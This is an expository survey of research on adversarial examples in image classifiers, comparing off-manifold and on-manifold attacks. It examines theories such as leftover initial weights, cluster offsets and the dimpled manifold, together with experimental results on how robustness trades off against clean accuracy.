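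A robust boundary may also have to be more complicated. The decision boundary of a ReLU network, the most common kind, consists of flat pieces. In the plane, three straight segments are enough to separate circles of radius 1 and 3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula gives a minimum of 8 segments for a boundary that stays 0.9 away from both circles, and 23 for one that stays 0.99 away. A network of fixed size could have too few pieces for a robust boundary and start to misclassify clean data. This loss of accuracy would come from the narrow gap between the classes, and it would arise even at codimension 1.

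### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues found that a trained network is steep in directions in which its data never vary partly because it starts out steep there and training does not flatten it. Neither the tilt nor the codimension explains this steepness.

Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i\cdot x,\, 0),$$

and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. Each output weight $u_i$ is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ and stays fixed. Each $w_i$ starts as a random Gaussian vector with variance $1/d$ per coordinate, a standard choice, and gradient descent then adjusts it. All the data lie in a flat subspace $P$ of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ directions orthogonal to the data.

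For a training input $x_j$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a multiple of $x_j$ (zero if the neuron is inactive, meaning $w_i \cdot x_j$ is negative). Every update therefore moves $w_i by a combination of training inputs, which all lie in $P$, so the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$ keeps its random initial value throughout training.

These leftover weights have no effect on the data, because their dot product with any point of $P$ is zero. They matter as soon as an input leaves $P$. At a point $x_0$ in $P$ with $a$ active neurons, the off-subspace gradient of $N$ is the sum of $a$ leftover vectors, each multiplied by $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. A leftover vector has expected squared length $\ell/d$, and independent random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, so the sum has expected squared length $a\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least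 $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the length of this gradient is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

Suppose that CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in the subspace of the 216 principal components that hold 95% of their variance. Then $\ell$ is 2,856 out of 3,072, and with half the neurons active the bound is about 0.48. An attack can use the steepest off-subspace direction, in which the effects of the leftover weights add up. A step of length 1 in that direction changes $N$ by about 0.48 or more. Through the same weights, a typical random step of length 1 changes $N$ by only about 0.01.

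If $N(x_0) = 2$, which corresponds to a confidence of 88%, a gradient of 0.48 requires a step of about 4.2 to change the network's answer. That is about eight times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues instead compare the step with the input, whose length they take to be about $\sqrt d$ (55 here). The output at the points nearest the boundary grows only as a power of $\log d$, so the step is small relative to the input when the dimension is large enough.

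A steep gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons switch on and off along the way. A further theorem constructs one. To overturn a positive answer, the attacker adds up the leftover vectors of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracts those of all neurons with positive ones. With high probability, a perturbation in this direction changes the answer, and its length is at most

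$$8\sqrt2\; N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{a'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $a'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current answer. (For a negative answer, the attacker reverses the direction and uses $|N(x_0)|$.) The direction doesn't depend on the input except for its sign, so a single pattern works for every point in the subspace.

This theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which Melamed and colleagues attribute to their proof technique. With $\ell = 2{,}856$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the network can have at most eight neurons. The constants are also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and opposed to the answer, the length bound is about 47 times $N(x_0)$. For $N(x_0) = 2$, that is 94, which is longer than the inputs. The theorem describes a trend as dimensions grow but gives no useful guarantee at the size of CIFAR-10.

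The leftover weights come from initialisation, so starting with smaller weights makes them smaller. Reducing the initial standard deviation from $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ brings the off-subspace gradient below $1/\sqrt d$. In the CIFAR-10 example, this bound is 0.018 and the leftover weights are 78 times smaller. ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights, has the same effect more slowly. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, they take about 87,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 78.

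In this model, robustness to off-subspace perturbations requires no loss of accuracy. Deleting the leftover weights would leave every answer on the data unchanged, because those weights contribute nothing there. An experiment on a three-layer network is consistent with this. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST digits onto 32 principal components and reduced the initial scale of the first layer. Unconstrained attacks and attacks orthogonal to the subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size as before.

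The argument depends heavily on the data being flat. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image may be tangent at another, and training on the second image changes the weights in that direction. The weights keep their initial values only in directions orthogonal to all the data. Real CIFAR-10 images also have 5% of their variance outside the 216 components, so training changes the weights somewhat in every direction. The proofs cover two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns, and Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case open.

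### Offsets between clusters

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) doubt that leftover weights are the main cause. If training runs to convergence, the trained part of the weights grows without limit and the leftover part becomes negligible by comparison. They accept that leftover weights matter when training stops early. According to Melamed and colleagues, training always stops early, because the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, and progress effectively halts once the smallest correct output reaches about $\log^2 d$.

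Haldar and colleagues propose a mechanism that still operates after a network has converged. In their model, the data form several clusters, each with one label. Within a cluster, points vary in only $k$ of the $d$ input directions. Each cluster also has its own random offset, which can point in any direction, including the $d - k$ directions in which no cluster varies. Every point in a cluster shares the same offset, so the offset helps predict the label. A converged network's weights are built from training points, which include these offsets, so its output changes quickly along the off-manifold directions that separate the two classes' offsets.

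For two-layer networks that learn both layers, there are proven upper bounds on the size of the off-manifold perturbation needed to change the answer. As the codimension (also called the dimension gap) grows, the ℓ2 bound falls and levels off, while the ℓ∞ bound goes to zero. The bounds differ mostly because a perturbation can be spread over more values. Spread evenly, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 changes each value by 0.009 in an image with 3,072 values, but by only 0.0013 in an ImageNet image with 150,528.

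Simulations support their side of the dispute. When the clusters had offsets, small initial weights and ℓ2 regularisation made networks only slightly more robust and left them about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks as before. The evidence from real images is harder to tie to a mechanism. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, enlarging the 28 × 28 images to, for example, 34 × 34. Smaller ℓ2 attacks were then enough to change the network's answer, and the size needed levelled off as the border widened, as the theory predicts. But the border is the same grey for every digit, so it contains no offset that could distinguish one class from another. If anything, the added directions resemble the unused ones that Melamed and colleagues studied.

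They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Between 64 × 64 and 320 × 320 pixels, the input dimension rises from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's own dimension rises only from 29 to 31. The networks were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks at higher resolution. Almost any theory would predict this, because an attacker can enlarge a low-resolution perturbation along with the image and can also use finer patterns.

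Deleting leftover weights doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but ignoring offsets can. Offsets are real differences between the classes, an instance of predictive but fragile features, so a network that ignores them loses information. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, this loss need not cause errors, because the cluster centres also differ along the manifold. For photographs, nobody can tell in advance how much of the useful information lies in such offsets.

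### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold model, which is meant for deep networks and curved manifolds. The images can be pictured as a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with cats and dogs scattered across it. The decision boundary is a second sheet that almost coincides with the first, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the dogs, rather than the set of vertical walls one might expect between them. The network therefore assigns the label "dog" to a region directly underneath every cat, although nothing in that region looks like a dog.

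According to the model, training reaches this arrangement in two phases. The boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the image manifold ("clinging"), then bends more slowly to pass on the correct side of each group of training images ("dimpling"). Shamir and colleagues suggest that networks end up this way because it is easy, since a shallow bend is enough to classify an image confidently if the scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold.

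Suppose that neighbouring images of a cat and a dog are a distance of 2 apart, and the decision boundary crosses the data manifold midway between them at an angle $\varphi$. Each image is then at a distance of $\sin\varphi$ from the boundary. This distance is about 0.1 at 6° and reaches 1 only when the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Adversarial training has to deepen the dimples, so the boundary must turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes and may miss small clusters, which lowers clean accuracy. Of these theories, theirs comes closest to claiming that off-manifold examples cause the loss, but the argument is qualitative and doesn't predict the size of the loss. It also doesn't make the loss unavoidable, since a boundary perpendicular to the manifold would separate the same images with a larger margin,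 although it is difficult to train a network to produce one.

In this model, deeper dimples make the route along the manifold to the other side of the boundary relatively shorter, so the gradient should align more closely with the manifold. Consistent with this, Bordt and colleagues found that on their generated digits, a much larger fraction of the gradient lay along the manifold after adversarial training.

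The direct evidence for the two phases comes mainly from small synthetic problems, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space, where one can plot the boundary after each stage of training and see it cling to the data and then dimple. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard deep network. The distance dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That is compatible with clinging, but the distance was already small before training, and a fall in the average distance to the boundary doesn't determine its shape. A network whose scores became steeper in every direction could produce the same curve.

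One attack was confined to the tangent space and another to the normal directions. The second, off-manifold attack needed a perturbation only slightly longer than the unconstrained attack did, and the result looked like faint noise around the object. The on-manifold perturbations were longer and made visual sense. To turn an aeroplane into a bird, for example, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were too small to notice.

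The difference in length is weak evidence for dimples, since most of it comes from the small number of tangent directions. The pictures are more informative because they show that an attack restricted to the manifold shortens a plane's wings. This wouldn't happen if the network were merely smooth in the tangent directions, so it must have some sensitivity to meaningful changes along the manifold. Attacks normally don't reveal this sensitivity because a smaller change off the manifold is enough to fool the network. Shamir and colleagues caution that their autoencoder may overestimate the manifold's dimension, and they leave open why one adversarial example often fools several different networks.

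Salvatore and colleagues object to manifold-based explanations of adversarial examples in general. They argue that fragility off the manifold can't be the full explanation, since Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too. This rules out the dimpled model as a complete theory, but not as an account of why the off-manifold examples are so much closer than the on-manifold ones.

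### How much of the input space a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues replace the data manifold with a set defined by the network, which they call the network's perceptual manifold. For a class such as "cat", this set contains every possible input to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat. They hypothesize that the set has far too many dimensions and fills so much of the input space that every image, whatever it shows, lies close to it.

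To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9 and repeat the procedure up to a million times. They measure the dimension of the resulting cloud mainly by its participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

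where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the cloud along its $j$-th principal direction. If the cloud varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second estimate, which compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. The pattern was similar for an ImageNet network and for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. For CLIP, a prompt of random letters produced a set of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

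One objection is that the set is full-dimensional by definition. The network's probabilities vary continuously with the input, so if it gives an image a 0.95 probability of being a cat, it gives all sufficiently similar images a probability above 0.9. The set therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball. The same is true for every network and for people, who still confidently recognise a cat after a tiny change to any pixel. A collection of natural photographs leaves out these slightly altered cats, so it isn't the human counterpart of the set.

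The objection only partly applies to the participation ratio, which measures how variance is distributed rather than formal dimension. A box with ten sides of length 1 and 3,062 sides of length 0.01 is full-dimensional, but its ratio is about 10.6. A human-like classifier could in principle have a low ratio.

The starting noise is a more serious difficulty. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its true ratio is 3,072, and estimating it from $n$ samples gives about $d/(1 + d/n)$. For a million samples that is 3,063, and the reported value is about 3,060. For ImageNet the same formula gives about 130,800, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000. The dimension reported for an ordinary network's set is therefore almost exactly that of the starting noise. The sampler stops at the first confident point, which for an ordinary network is very near the start. If they had computed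 the ratio from samples that started at photographs, which also need little movement, it would probably have been close to that of photographs.

A small step from almost any noise image is still enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat, and another small step is enough to make it confidently answer "truck".

The comparison between networks also holds despite both objections, because every network's set is open and every run starts from the same kind of noise. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower participation ratio, which fell to about 250 for the most robust networks. The average squared distance from the starting noise rose from near zero to about 600, somewhat more than the 512 expected between two random images. A network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of only 80 to 140 for deer, dogs and horses, and some of its samples for these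 classes were recognisable animals. Robust networks evidently give confident labels to arbitrary noise less readily, and the changes needed to reach a confident label have more structure in common.

Part of this trend may come from the 90% probability threshold. When robust networks classify a test image correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of only 60–70%, whereas ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. The threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks, and the sampler has to move further to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues also had to add noise or momentum to the sampling for some of the more robust networks, and the sampling failed for two combinations of network and class.

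The correlation also doesn't show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. A network whose scores change slowly will resist small perturbations, and the sampler will also have to travel further from the noise, so the slow change in scores could cause both. The distances are also on different scales. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, while a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget has a length of at most 1.74. One adversarially trained network reached 43% robust accuracy although its ratios ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples still looked like noise. It had become considerably more robust near real photographs but was still easy to fool far from them.

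## Adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold

Some adversarial examples stay on the data manifold. They are plausible images that the network misclassifies, even though each is close to an image it classifies correctly. If the loss of clean accuracy comes from training on off-manifold examples, training on these instead should avoid it.

### Perturbing the latent code

Stutz and colleagues call $\tilde x$, a perturbed version of an image $x$ with label $y$, an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier $f$ gets it wrong, $f(\tilde x) \neq y$, while $y$ remains the most probable label under the true data distribution $p$:

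$$p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \quad \text{for every other label } y'.$$

The second condition excludes perturbations that change the right answer. Suppose each input is a single number, equal to 0 for every member of one class and $\varepsilon$ for every member of the other. Moving an input from 0 to $\varepsilon$ stays within a budget of $\varepsilon$ but produces a member of the second class, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct.

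Nobody knows $p$ for real images, so Stutz and colleagues approximate the manifold of each class with a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained alongside a second network that penalises unrealistic output. Their attack encodes the image as a latent code $z$ of ten numbers, looks for a harmful change $\zeta$ to the code, and decodes the result:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta.$$

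The attack backpropagates the loss through the classifier and then the decoder, and each step changes the code to raise the loss. It takes up to 40 steps with $\eta = 0.3$. The resulting image is always an output of the decoder, so it lies on the approximate manifold. For the FONTS letters, the drawing program serves as the decoder, and the attack can only shift, shear, scale or rotate the letter.

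The resulting changes make visual sense. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold examples were considerably harder to find than regular ones and usually changed the pixels more.

Training a separate decoder for each class is meant to preserve the label, since a decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s. This is not guaranteed, and some decoded letters were malformed. With a single VAE-GAN trained on all the classes, some examples crossed into another class even when $\eta$ was reduced to 0.1.

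Stutz and colleagues also explain why ordinary gradient attacks rarely find on-manifold adversarial examples. If the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, its derivative in every tangent direction is zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to the manifold and the attack's first step leaves it. When an on-manifold adversarial example exists, the loss can be constant only near the image, because it must rise somewhere along the manifold between the image and that example.

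### Errors on the manifold and ordinary test errors

According to Stutz and colleagues, on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors. The data distribution could have produced any of them, and any that appeared in the test set would lower clean accuracy, whereas off-manifold errors never affect it.

To test this, they trained five classifiers at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. They compared the test error with the attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified test images that the attack turned into errors. Both fell as the training set grew, and the two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST. The relationship was looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator's images resembled real classification errors less closely. The relationship also held with other network architectures and with ℓ2 attacks.

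The success rate of regular attacks, on the other hand, barely changed with test error, except for adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that for a fixed type of model, better generalisation doesn't reduce regular robustness. Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. Against one type of network, regular attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time whatever the test error, so the success rate could hardly rise. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, they also looked at the average perturbation size, which can vary even when every attack succeeds, and reached the same conclusion.

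On-manifold robustness and clean accuracy measure different things. Test error is the share of the data that the network gets wrong, while the on-manifold success rate depends on how many images have an error within the distance the attack is allowed to move them. A very small region of errors could be within that distance of almost every image.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives their radii as 1.0 and 1.3. A classifier that checks whether an input's norm exceeds 1.15 makes no errors, and its decision boundary is 0.15 away from both spheres. But for trained networks, most points on the spheres were close to a misclassified point that was also on the spheres, even when the error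 rate was below 1 in 10 million.

Among all error regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a round cap is farthest from the other points. But in high dimension, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator, so even a tiny cap is close to most of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers one ten-millionth of the surface is on average about 0.23 from a random point, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Doubling the 0.23 would require an error rate of about $2 \times 10^{-26}$. Gilmer and colleagues therefore conclude that only a lower test error can make a network substantially more robust on this dataset.

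The difficulty comes from the manifold's high dimension, not its codimension, which is only 1 for a sphere. In 20 dimensions, the same error rate would allow an average distance of about 1.0. Estimates of the manifold dimension for images of one CIFAR-10 class are around 10 to 20, so the effect is probably much weaker for photographs than for these spheres.

The nearest-neighbour classifier also fails on the spheres, although it handled the two circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell almost perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) explains that a point on the outer sphere is generally closer to points on the inner sphere than to other outer points. With radii of 1 and 1.3, the typical distance is 1.64 to an inner point and 1.84 to another outer point. The training points on the circles were dense enough to prevent this, but no feasible number of points is dense on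 a 500-dimensional sphere.

### Training on on-manifold examples

On-manifold adversarial training replaces the pixel attack in the training loop with the latent attack:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\, \mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta),\, y_n\big),$$

where $z_n$ is the code of the $n$-th training image. With the exact decoder for FONTS, Stutz and colleagues found that this raised clean accuracy significantly, especially when there were few training images. A learned decoder preserved the gain on FONTS. The gain was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and it faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose manifolds the VAE-GANs approximated less well.

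In another experiment, Stutz and colleagues used no generator and instead let the attack choose a shift, shear, scale and rotation for each training image. This restored the accuracy gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It also worked better than choosing the same kinds of transformation at random, so searching for difficult examples helped more than ordinary data augmentation alone. However, with one generator for all classes, on-manifold training gave slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, because too many examples had crossed into another class and so had the wrong label.

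On-manifold training had little effect on regular robustness. Regular adversarial training did improve it, and Stutz and colleagues attribute the accompanying loss of clean accuracy to off-manifold examples. The network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the actual task, which makes the learning problem harder. (With roughly twice the data, it could catch up with ordinary training on FONTS.)

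They also combined on-manifold and regular adversarial training. The mixture had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than regular adversarial training alone, so the trade-off remained. Regular adversarial training with a weaker attack, which stopped as soon as it fooled the network, also raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, without any on-manifold examples. The mixture's higher clean accuracy is therefore not specific evidence that off-manifold components had caused the loss of clean accuracy.

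### Latent attacks on adversarially trained networks

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that the field has paid too little attention to on-manifold examples. They compared standard training, regular adversarial training, latent-space adversarial training, and joint training on both kinds of adversarial example. Their generators were conditional autoencoders, which take the class label as an input, for every dataset except ImageNet. For ImageNet, they used StyleGAN, a stronger image generator, and followed the setup of an earlier method, dual manifold adversarial training.

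The table gives accuracy in per cent. "One-step" is the fast gradient sign method, applied either to the pixels or to the latent code.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | One-step, pixels | PGD, pixels | One-step, latent | PGD, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.82 | 47.38 | 3.92 | 42.37 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | Regular | 98.73 | 96.50 | 95.51 | 52.17 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.63 | 20.63 | 2.11 | 99.66 | 96.78 |
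| MNIST | Joint | 98.45 | 97.31 | 95.70 | 99.27 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.80 | 15.08 | 5.39 | 7.07 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Regular | 80.72 | 56.42 | 50.18 | 14.27 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.93 | 10.64 | 3.21 | 40.18 | 26.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 79.21 | 50.19 | 49.77 | 42.87 | 28.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 67.26 | 9.13 | 7.31 | 1.67 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Regular | 50.85 | 31.49 | 27.27 | 6.41 | 4.18 |
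| CIFAR-100 | Latent | 45.21 | 3.45 | 1.21 | 12.45 | 10.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Joint | 48.34 | 30.81 | 25.55 | 12.01 | 10.12 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.72 | 2.59 | 0.00 | – | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | Regular | 73.31 | 48.02 | 38.88 | – | 7.23 |
| ImageNet | Latent | 78.10 | 21.68 | 0.03 | – | 27.53 |
| ImageNet | Joint | 77.96 | 49.12 | 37.86 | – | 20.53 |

Each kind of training gives little protection against the other kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, the network given regular adversarial training kept 50.18% accuracy under pixel PGD but only 8.51% under latent PGD. The network given latent training kept 3.21% under pixel PGD and 26.66% under latent PGD. Joint training nearly matched the better of the two methods under each attack on MNIST, and it slightly exceeded latent training under latent attack on CIFAR-10.

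Latent training lowered clean accuracy by 12.87 points on CIFAR-10, more than regular training did, but raised it by 3.38 points on ImageNet. Generator quality is a likely reason for the difference. Xiao and colleagues report that even small changes to the latent code blurred the decoded CIFAR-10 images, and they chose StyleGAN for ImageNet because it is more powerful. This agrees with the pattern Stutz and colleagues found. On ImageNet, joint training also had 4.65 points more clean accuracy than regular training and only 1.02 points less accuracy under pixel PGD, although the joint network had also trained on regular adversarial examples.

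Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones against both standard and adversarially trained networks. For regularly trained networks, their table supports this on all four datasets. For standard networks, latent PGD was stronger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but pixel PGD was stronger on MNIST and ImageNet.

### Why the two budgets are not comparable

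The CIFAR-10 attacks had budgets of 8/255 for pixels and 0.1 for the latent code, and these numbers measure different things. If every latent number were multiplied by ten and the decoder divided its input by ten first, the decoder could still produce exactly the same images, but a latent budget of 0.1 would reach only a tenth as far. Xiao and colleagues chose their latent budgets based on the quality of the generated images and acknowledge that the resulting changes can be large in pixel space.

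With a linear generator, latent steps of the same size can change the image by different amounts. If the decoder multiplies each latent number by the standard deviation of the data in one principal direction, a latent step of 0.1 moves the image by 0.5 where the standard deviation is 5, and by 0.005 where it is 0.05. A latent budget therefore permits large changes in the directions in which images vary most.

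The latent attack also starts from a reconstruction that differs from the original image and may be blurred, so some of the errors may not come from the perturbation. The effect of decoding is visible on MNIST, where the latent-trained network was more accurate under the one-step latent attack (99.66%) than on clean images (98.63%). Accuracy on the unperturbed reconstructions would separate the effect of decoding from that of the perturbation, but the table doesn't include it.

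Xiao and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which the data are Gaussian, with variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, and training fits the means and variances. Regular adversarial training multiplies the fitted variance by

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \sqrt{\frac14 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i}},$$

where $L$ here is a constant that is larger for smaller budgets. With $L = 2$, the factor is 1.10 for a variance of 10 and 1.87 for a variance of 1, so the effect is strongest in directions in which the data vary little. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its fitted variance. Regular training therefore reduces the weight on low-variance directions the most, which lowers clean accuracy if the original weights were optimal.

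For latent training on data that fill the generator's subspace, the formula has $1/L$ in place of $1/(L\lambda_i)$. The factor is then the same in every direction, so the classifier's predictions on the data don't change. In this model, on-manifold training doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also doesn't improve robustness on the manifold, unlike in the experiments. The model is also a limited guide because its loss measures how improbable an input is. Off-manifold perturbations therefore raise the loss almost by definition, whereas a network's classification loss rises only if the perturbation lowers the probability the network assigns to the true label.

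### Comparing the two kinds at equal size

A fairer test limits both attacks to the same distance in pixel space. Xiao and colleagues did this by confining ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 to the principal components along which images of a class vary most (top components) or least (bottom components). An ordinary network's accuracy was 12% under attacks limited to the top 500 components, 22% under attacks limited to the bottom 500, and 5.27% under unrestricted attacks.

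When the number of directions was equal, the network was more vulnerable along those in which images vary more. This fits the earlier angle measurements, in which most perturbations were more tangential to the manifold than expected by chance. But a real attacker isn't limited to an equal number of each. Since 216 components hold 95% of CIFAR-10's variance, more than 2,800 remain for off-manifold attacks, and the bottom 500 are only the least variable of these. The top 500 also include some directions that one could reasonably call off-manifold.

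The corresponding figures for an adversarially trained network are unreliable. The reported accuracies are 58.74% against attacks on the bottom 1,000 components and 66.43% against attacks on the top 1,000. These would make the off-manifold attack stronger, but the passage's heading describes on-manifold attacks as stronger, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Swapping them would still leave both below the 73.22% accuracy reported for the same network under an unrestricted attack. An unrestricted attack can use every perturbation available to a restricted attack with the same budget, so restricting the attack should not lower accuracy. Either the budgets differed or at least one figure is wrong.

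The clean accuracies in this experiment also look swapped, with 92.14% for standard training and 95.71% for adversarial training. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues report 96.17% for adversarial training on the top 100 components and present this as an improvement in generalisation, while adversarial training on the bottom components never beats standard training. If 95.71% is the standard figure, the improvement is less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, training on the top 100 components brought no improvement. The difference between training on top and bottom components supports the claim that off-manifold examples are the ones that reduce clean accuracy, but it may also arise because an attack on only 100 components is weaker than one on thousands. A fair comparison would use perturbations that raise the loss equally.

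Many perturbations belong to neither pure kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, define the in-manifold risk as the probability that an error lies on the manifold within distance $\varepsilon$, and the normal risk as the probability that a perpendicular step of at most $\varepsilon$ causes an error. They prove that if the normal risk is exactly zero and $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the manifold's shape, then

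$$R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) \le R_{\text{std}} + R_{\text{in}}(2\varepsilon).$$

Here $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the risk under all perturbations within the budget, $R_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary error rate and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the in-manifold risk.

A normal risk of almost zero guarantees much less than a normal risk of exactly zero. In one counterexample, the data fill a line segment of length 1 in a plane and all have the same label. The decision boundary is at height 1 except above many very narrow intervals spread along the segment, where it drops to $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 intervals of total length 0.01, a perpendicular step succeeds for only 1% of the data, and a step along the segment never succeeds. But an attacker can cross the boundary from any point by moving about 0.01 sideways and just over 0.05 up, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

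When an attacker is limited to small pixel changes, the evidence suggests that off-manifold attacks are the greater danger to ordinary networks. Regular attacks nearly always leave the manifold, and they can succeed with smaller perturbations than on-manifold attacks, largely because they can move in many more directions. When the image only has to remain plausible, on-manifold attacks are a separate danger, and regular adversarial training seems to do little against them, judging by the CIFAR-10 figure of 8.51%. Xiao and colleagues' experiments don't show that an on-manifold change is more dangerous than an off-manifold change of the same size when the attacker can use every off-manifold direction.

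### Transfer attacks near the manifold

The comparison changes again if the attacker can't inspect the target network. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target. Off-manifold directions could be less useful here if networks respond to them differently. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) proposes searching the latent space of a pretrained generative model, on the grounds that the model's structure favours changes that fool several architectures.

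Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, search in pixel space but try to keep the search near the manifold. At each step, they pass the altered image through an operation that suppresses fine noise and compute the gradient on the result. They also learn a starting perturbation that works on slightly varied copies of the substitute network. The perturbation must still stay within an ordinary pixel budget of 0.03.

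The method raised the average success rate on ImageNet images from 22.52% to 39.28% across 16 attack configurations and 12 target networks. Liu and colleagues also tested the anchoring operation and the learned start separately with plain PGD. Anchoring alone raised the success rate by about five points, from 15.24% to 20.21%. The learned start alone raised it to 20.04%, and the two together raised it to 28.59%.

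Even those five points may not be due to the manifold. The default anchoring operation is image resizing, which contains no model of what images look like and mainly removes fine detail. The attack also returns the perturbed image itself, not its resized version, so nothing forces the result to lie near the manifold. Replacing resizing with some diffusion models added another four to five points. This fits the manifold explanation better, but those models also remove fine noise. Measuring how far the successful examples lie from the manifold would help separate the two explanations.

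Staying strictly on a generator's manifold can also make an attack weaker. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that the generator has only $k$ latent dimensions to search and reconstructs the original image imperfectly. The paper proposes adding the difference between two generated images to the original image. This widens the search to $2k$ dimensions and lets the attack start from the exact original, since the difference is zero when the two generated images are identical. However, the sum generally doesn't lie on the generator's manifold.

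## When robustness must cost accuracy and when it need not

In some cases, a classifier can become more robust without losing accuracy, as a linear example shows. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates. The first equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other 99 are always zero in the data. The classifier gives the first coordinate a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 0.1, and it predicts the sign of the weighted sum. On clean data the sum equals the label, so clean accuracy is 100%.

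The margin is the label times the weighted sum, and the answer is right when the margin is positive. An ℓ∞ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so it lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With a budget of 0.2, the worst-case margin is

$$1 - 0.2\,(1 + 99 \times 0.1) = 1 - 0.2 \times 10.9 = -1.18.$$

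The attack succeeds on every input, and 1.98 of the 2.18 it takes off the margin comes from coordinates in which the data never vary. Setting those 99 weights to zero raises the worst-case margin to 0.8 and robust accuracy from 0% to 100%. No clean prediction changes, because those weights only ever multiplied zeros. (The untrained orthogonal weights that Melamed and colleagues studied are of the same kind.)

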